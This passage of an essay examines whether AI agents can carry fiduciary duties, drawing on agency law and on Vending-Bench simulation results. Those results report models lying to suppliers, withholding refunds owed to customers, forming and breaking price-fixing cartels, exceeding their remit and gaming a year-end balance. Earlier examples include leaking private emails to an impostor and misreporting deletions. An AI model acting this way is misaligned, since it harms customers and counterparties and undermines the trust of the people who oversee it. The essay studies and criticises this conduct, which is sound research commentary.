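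Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work as well on AI agents. Pay and penalties might not influence them, and their decisions may be too fast and too opaque for people to monitor. He proposes new technical and legal systems to make their activities visible and settle who is liable.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to identify harms, then look for engineering ways to prevent them instead of imposing human duties on software. An AI agent usually acts through other companies' interfaces, which can reject its requests. An interface that blocks payments above $50,000 restrains the agent more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person.

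Automated checks work well for limits on authority but much less well for loyalty. The seller's computer can check that a payment is below $500, but not whether the agent chose that seller for the wrong reason. Desai and Riedl accept that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to make both part of alignment training. They also propose that agents explain their plans beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes instead of only correcting them afterwards.

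### Whether AI agents can owe these duties

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents aren't ready to be agents in the legal sense. Under American law, an agent must be loyal, disclose what matters, take care and obey lawful instructions. They argue that each duty assumes abilities that AI agents lack. Some of their examples come from a 2026 study by Shapira and others.

| Duty | What the duty assumes | What happened |
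|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent serves only its principal | Agents released 124 emails containing private data after an outsider called the request urgent |
| Disclosure | The agent can report accurately what it has done | An agent said it had deleted names that were still in its current session |
| Care | The agent works to a recognized standard | An agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email |
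| Obedience | The agent can tell its principal from an impostor | A false display name was enough to obtain administrator access |

These cases show that such failures happen, but they don't show how often. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the systems may look different a year later, and some of the research they cite on models' self-knowledge dates from 2022 and 2023. It is harder to dismiss their objection that a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that leaves out what really influenced the answer. If an AI agent had kept the Kodak shares, it could have produced an excellent memorandum for the file with almost no effort, and a court would learn little from it.

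Langbein would relax the strict rule against conflicts of interest because modern courts can question trustees and rely on their records. If neither works on an AI agent, the court is back in something like the position of Chancery, and his own reasoning favours a strict ban. The family could forbid its agent to buy anything that earns the provider a commission, and an auditor could check compliance without knowing why the agent chose each investment. An investigator could also run a copy of the agent on the same choice with the commission removed, which Chancery could never do with a trustee. If the copy picks a different fund, the commission probably influenced the original choice.

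The duty of prudence may be easier to apply to AI agents than Cheong and colleagues suggest. They say that no profession of AI agents exists to set a standard of care, and that benchmarks only rank models. But a court could apply the standard it already uses for human trustees, because keeping 71% of a widow's stock portfolio in one company is just as risky when software makes the decision as when a bank officer does.

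### Who would pay

Cheong and colleagues' most basic objection is that liability can't deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Andrew Lo, who invented Capital Decimation Partners, made the same point about financial advice in comments to CNBC, reported in IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. He said that AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers, but that a duty to put the client first has "no teeth" without personal liability. In a poll by the company Intuit Credit Karma, 66% of Americans who had used generative AI said they had asked it for financial advice.

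The objection is convincing against making the software itself liable, but the company that provides an AI agent could owe the duties and answer for what the agent does. The bank in the Janes case was not a person either. It acted through its officers, and the courts made it pay because it had money and could change how they worked. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) proposes roughly the same approach for AI, in which the company would owe users loyalty and care and would have to build systems that pursue users' goals and work reliably.

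A human trustee who uses an AI agent can also carry the duties, and the family can sue him if he relies on the agent carelessly. If a family member runs the agent herself, the family bears any loss unless the provider accepts responsibility, and trading platforms' terms generally leave losses with the customer.

If the duty falls on a provider, the family might struggle to prove whose decision caused the harm, because one company may train the model, another may host it and a third may build the agent. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence, and holding them strictly liable for certain kinds of harm. A provider also serves clients whose interests conflict. For example, if a thousand families own the same falling share, the provider's agents can't sell first for all of them.

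Small losses are also hard to recover. If a provider steers a million families into a fund that costs each of them an extra $200 a year, together they lose $200 million a year, but no family will hire a lawyer to recover $200. A regulator would have to act for all of them, or they would have to sue as a group. If either action succeeded, the provider could correct every copy of its agent at once, which is impossible with 10,000 human advisers.

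Existing rules only partly cover AI agents that manage other people's assets. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes fiduciary duties on advisory firms, and these duties still apply when a firm uses AI. IBTimes UK notes that other people who give financial advice, such as stockbrokers and insurance agents, may have different obligations. A federal rule would have covered advisers who recommend moving money out of workplace retirement plans, but it failed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court.

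The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate obligations for providers, deployers and distributors of AI systems, but it doesn't create a general duty of loyalty to the user. The Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers strictly liable for defects and allows courts to presume some facts that an injured person would struggle to prove, but it covers injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial loss. If an AI agent lost a family's savings on bad investments, the family would have to rely on other laws.

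## How AI agents behave when told to maximise a balance

A family would need fewer limits and legal remedies if AI agents behaved well without them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives a language model a small simulated business to run, with the sole goal of ending the year with as much money as possible.

### A vending machine with $500

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and manages one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses this fee more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

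In the simulation, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch. Deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

The score is the bank balance on the last day, averaged over several runs. The instructions tell the model that only this balance counts, not unrealized profits. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a blunter instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the balance. The stated goal leaves out suppliers, customers and the law.

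A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several machines at the same location and has a different model run each one. The models can email and trade with each other, but each is scored only on its own balance.

When Andon Labs introduced the original test in February 2025, the models' main problem was losing track of what they were doing. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. Running out of working memory didn't seem to be the cause.

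Newer models keep going for the whole year. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average, at $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

### Lies, refunds and cartels from February to June

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a balance of just over $8,000 across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*.

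Some of this money came from deceiving suppliers. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 won a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had also been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. The business magazine Inc. quotes another email, in which the model said that other distributors were offering chips for 50 to 80 cents. Andon Labs found that the model had invented these offers.

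Opus 4.6 also withheld refunds from customers who complained about faulty products. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars this way.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 faced Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. It organized a cartel to fix prices, and bottled water rose to $3. Futurism also reports that it sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

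In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the result, but Andon Labs also later reported that Opus 4.7 was deceptive and GPT-5.5 was not. When the models played alone, however, Opus 4.7 earned more, $10,937 against $7,524.

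Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in the previous Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one game it agreed to collude, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

It was also much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership" upgrade. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Most of these failures have nothing to do with honesty, but the supplier prices might, because Opus 4.7 lied when it negotiated and nobody has worked out how much of its discount came from the lies.

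In June, Claude Fable 5 was more deceptive again and earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel and finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in four of its 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. Part of it may arise because Fable 5 sent its rivals about six times as many emails. But even after allowing for this, Fable 5 sent emails about coordinating prices at more than double Opus 4.8's rate.

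### Who won in July

Press reports disagree about the next round, in which Claude Opus 5 met OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A RuntimeWire headline says that Opus 5 colluded with its rivals to win.

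Both reports mix up two tests. Opus 5 earned its $11,182 in the solo version, where it had no rivals to collude with. In the arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5's solo record beat Opus 4.7's result by only $245, far less than the margin of error Andon Labs gives for either average.

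Inc. Russia describes how the first cartel fell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

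Such agreements rarely last because a machine can earn more by undercutting the others. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a week between them, and customers go to the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 and makes $192. If a second machine matches that price, those two make $96 each, still more than under the agreement, and the third makes nothing.

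Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, but we can't say which was the least reliable partner without knowing how many agreements each model made. Opus 5 started a wholesale business, offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds that it owed.

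TechFeed notes that five days before the RuntimeWire article appeared, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may rarely deceive people across a wide range of tests but do so quite often in the one test that rewards only money.

### The September results

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results, from six solo runs of each model and four arena games between the three. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530 in the arena, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7.

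Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged the reduced amounts. It quoted 95 cents for a can of Coke that had cost it about $1.20. It also said that it had dealt with the old distributor for months, though it had done so for only about three weeks.

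Some conduct had improved. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time. But GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct, alone or in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it was never charged for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
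| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; ignored refund requests; joined cartels and broke them |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers; denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a cartel and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
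| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers; withheld refunds; organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; never accepted collusion |

The honest models are at the top and bottom of this table, so a model can score high without lying. The table doesn't show how honesty affected their earnings, because Astra might have earned even more by lying and GPT-5.5 might have earned less. Measuring that effect would require comparing the same model with and without the lies.

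### Real profit at other people's expense

The balance stands for the profit of the company that owns the machine. Most of the reported tricks made that company richer, so they weren't gaming.

In another lie, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. If the new supplier had matched the false price on 3,000 cans, the company would have saved $1,050 and the supplier would have received $1,050 less. The account would have recorded the company's gain correctly. The family's manager did much the same when he stopped repairing the heating in the flats. An objective that omits effects on other people permits both actions, and is incomplete in the sense that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

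A few of the tricks do partly game the balance, because it omits what the company owes. If a model finishes the year with $8,000 but has ignored $500 of valid refund claims, the company is worth only $7,500. The same applies to a duplicate shipment that the model hides from the supplier. A cartel may be worse, because price-fixing is illegal in the United States and a real company could face fines and lawsuits long after the year it earned the money.

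The scoring also rewards the model for ignoring what happens after the last day, because unsold stock and a supplier's trust add nothing to the final score. A model that stopped restocking in December and sold everything off would raise its balance but leave its employer with an empty machine. This would be gaming the score in the full sense, even though the model would be following its instructions exactly. The family's ten-year target has the same flaw, since it gives no weight to what happens after the ten years end.

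These cases need different remedies. The company could fix the empty machine and the unpaid refunds by counting stock as an asset and refunds as a debt. These changes would not have protected the supplier who believed the false quote. To prevent such lies, the company has to tell the agent not to lie, or use one that doesn't lie even without that instruction.

### Did the instruction invite it?

The simplest defence of the models is that they did what they were told. Someone who says "whatever it takes" and promises to judge an agent only by its balance has arguably given it permission to bluff suppliers and turn away complaints. A human employee given the same instructions might well conclude that his boss didn't want to hear about ethics.

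The "whatever it takes" instruction can't fully explain the misconduct, because some models behaved well in the same game. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel it was offered, and Astra earned the highest balance on record without lying. Opus 5.5 is stronger evidence, because it lied to suppliers but rejected collusion under a single set of instructions. The wording probably encourages misconduct, but the amount varies by model.

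The instruction also permits less than it seems to. Under agency law, an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions, so an employer who says "whatever it takes" has not authorized the agent to form a cartel. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker walks around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention vases. We should expect a model that can explain competition law in detail to respect unstated limits at least as well.

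A second defence is that nobody got hurt, because the suppliers and customers were simulated. The models often knew this, so on this view their deception was like bluffing in poker, which we don't call dishonest. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that models now have a good grasp of their situation, whereas a few years ago many didn't realize they were AI systems.

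This seems to me the better of the two defences, and it limits what we can learn from the results about real suppliers and customers. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, doesn't think it is a reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, he replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. A model that mistook a real shop for a simulation would treat its customers as it treats simulated ones.

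The models' reasoning also fits the defence badly. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A player who thought nothing in the game mattered would have no reason to refuse. Andon Labs suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Fable 5 decides what to refuse by how easily someone could detect the act rather than how much harm it would do. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a choice, so none of this is conclusive.

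An agent can also behave well for doubtful reasons. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, reasoning that collusion was probably against the rules and that another player might report it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because "ethics and integrity matter more". A model that behaves well only because it expects punishment may stop once it notices that the management never responds to complaints.

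The results have other weaknesses. Most averages come from five or six runs. Andon Labs designs the test, chooses which emails to publish and benefits from the publicity when models running vending machines form a cartel. Inc. Russia says the researchers themselves see the test more as a source of observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness, which is about right. The test shows convincingly that several leading models will lie for money when given a careless instruction, but it can't show how often they would lie if the instruction were careful.

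The careless instruction is still worth testing, because people give careless instructions. The family's own instruction doesn't mention honesty either.

### Changing only the wording

The natural next experiment is to run the same model several times, changing only the instructions. One group of runs would keep "whatever it takes", another would drop the phrase, and a third would add a sentence such as "Obey the law, tell the truth and pay the refunds you owe." Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Vending-Bench.

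If the phrase causes the lying, lies should become much rarer in the second group. If the models fill every gap in the objective with whatever earns the most, dropping the phrase will change little, but adding the sentence will change a lot. The worst result would be a model that still lies in the third group, because then the family couldn't solve the problem by writing a better mandate. Comparing the balances would also show how much money honesty costs, which comparisons between different models can't show.

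This would not be expensive. If a model refused valid refunds in three quarters of its runs under one wording and in a third under another, 20 to 25 runs of each would probably be enough to detect the difference. By Andon Labs' figures, a solo year costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so 50 runs would cost about $5,200 with Sol and $23,800 with Opus.

Hiding from an agent that its world is simulated would be much harder, so it helps to look at agents that have run real shops.

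### AI agents in real shops

Andon Labs and Anthropic began with Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a real vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. Its main fault was that it let staff talk it into discounts and free items, and it lost money.

A later machine at the Wall Street Journal did no better. Futurism reports that it started with a balance of $1,000, and that one agent ran it while a second acted as chief executive. The business went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

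These agents harmed the owner by pleasing the customers, while the simulated ones often harmed the customers to benefit the owner. This difference doesn't show that models are kind in reality and ruthless in simulations, because the early shops used older models with different instructions, and their customers were clever people who enjoyed seeing what they could get. An agent that gives money to anyone with a good story would also manage the family's fund badly.

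By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than 500 customers and $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 a machine before costs. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, and they paid Andon Labs a fee when they needed boxes carried.

Project Vend's second phase went better than the first. The consultancy IntuitionLabs points out that this phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can say which of them helped. The revised instructions might otherwise have been a real-world test of whether wording matters.

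Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the vending machine project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, describes an agent called Mona that has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on an event it held for publicity.

Mona's event shows how little an owner can learn about a real business from its balance. The event may have been a sensible investment that will bring in customers next year, or the agent may have overspent and justified it afterwards, but the balance falls by the same amount either way. Judging Mona only by the year-end balance would discourage sensible investment as well as waste, so the owner would also have to look at what Mona bought and whether new customers came.

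The Lobstar Wilde transfer, in which a trading bot gave away all it had instead of a small tip, also involved real money. It was an error like the forgotten orders of 2025, unlike the cartels, because it did not serve the bot's goal. A goal that also covered honesty, customers and suppliers would not have prevented it. Opus 4.8's $9,000 membership was also a mistake, even though Opus 4.8 was one of the better-behaved models in the series. A family choosing an agent therefore has to check its competence separately from its honesty.
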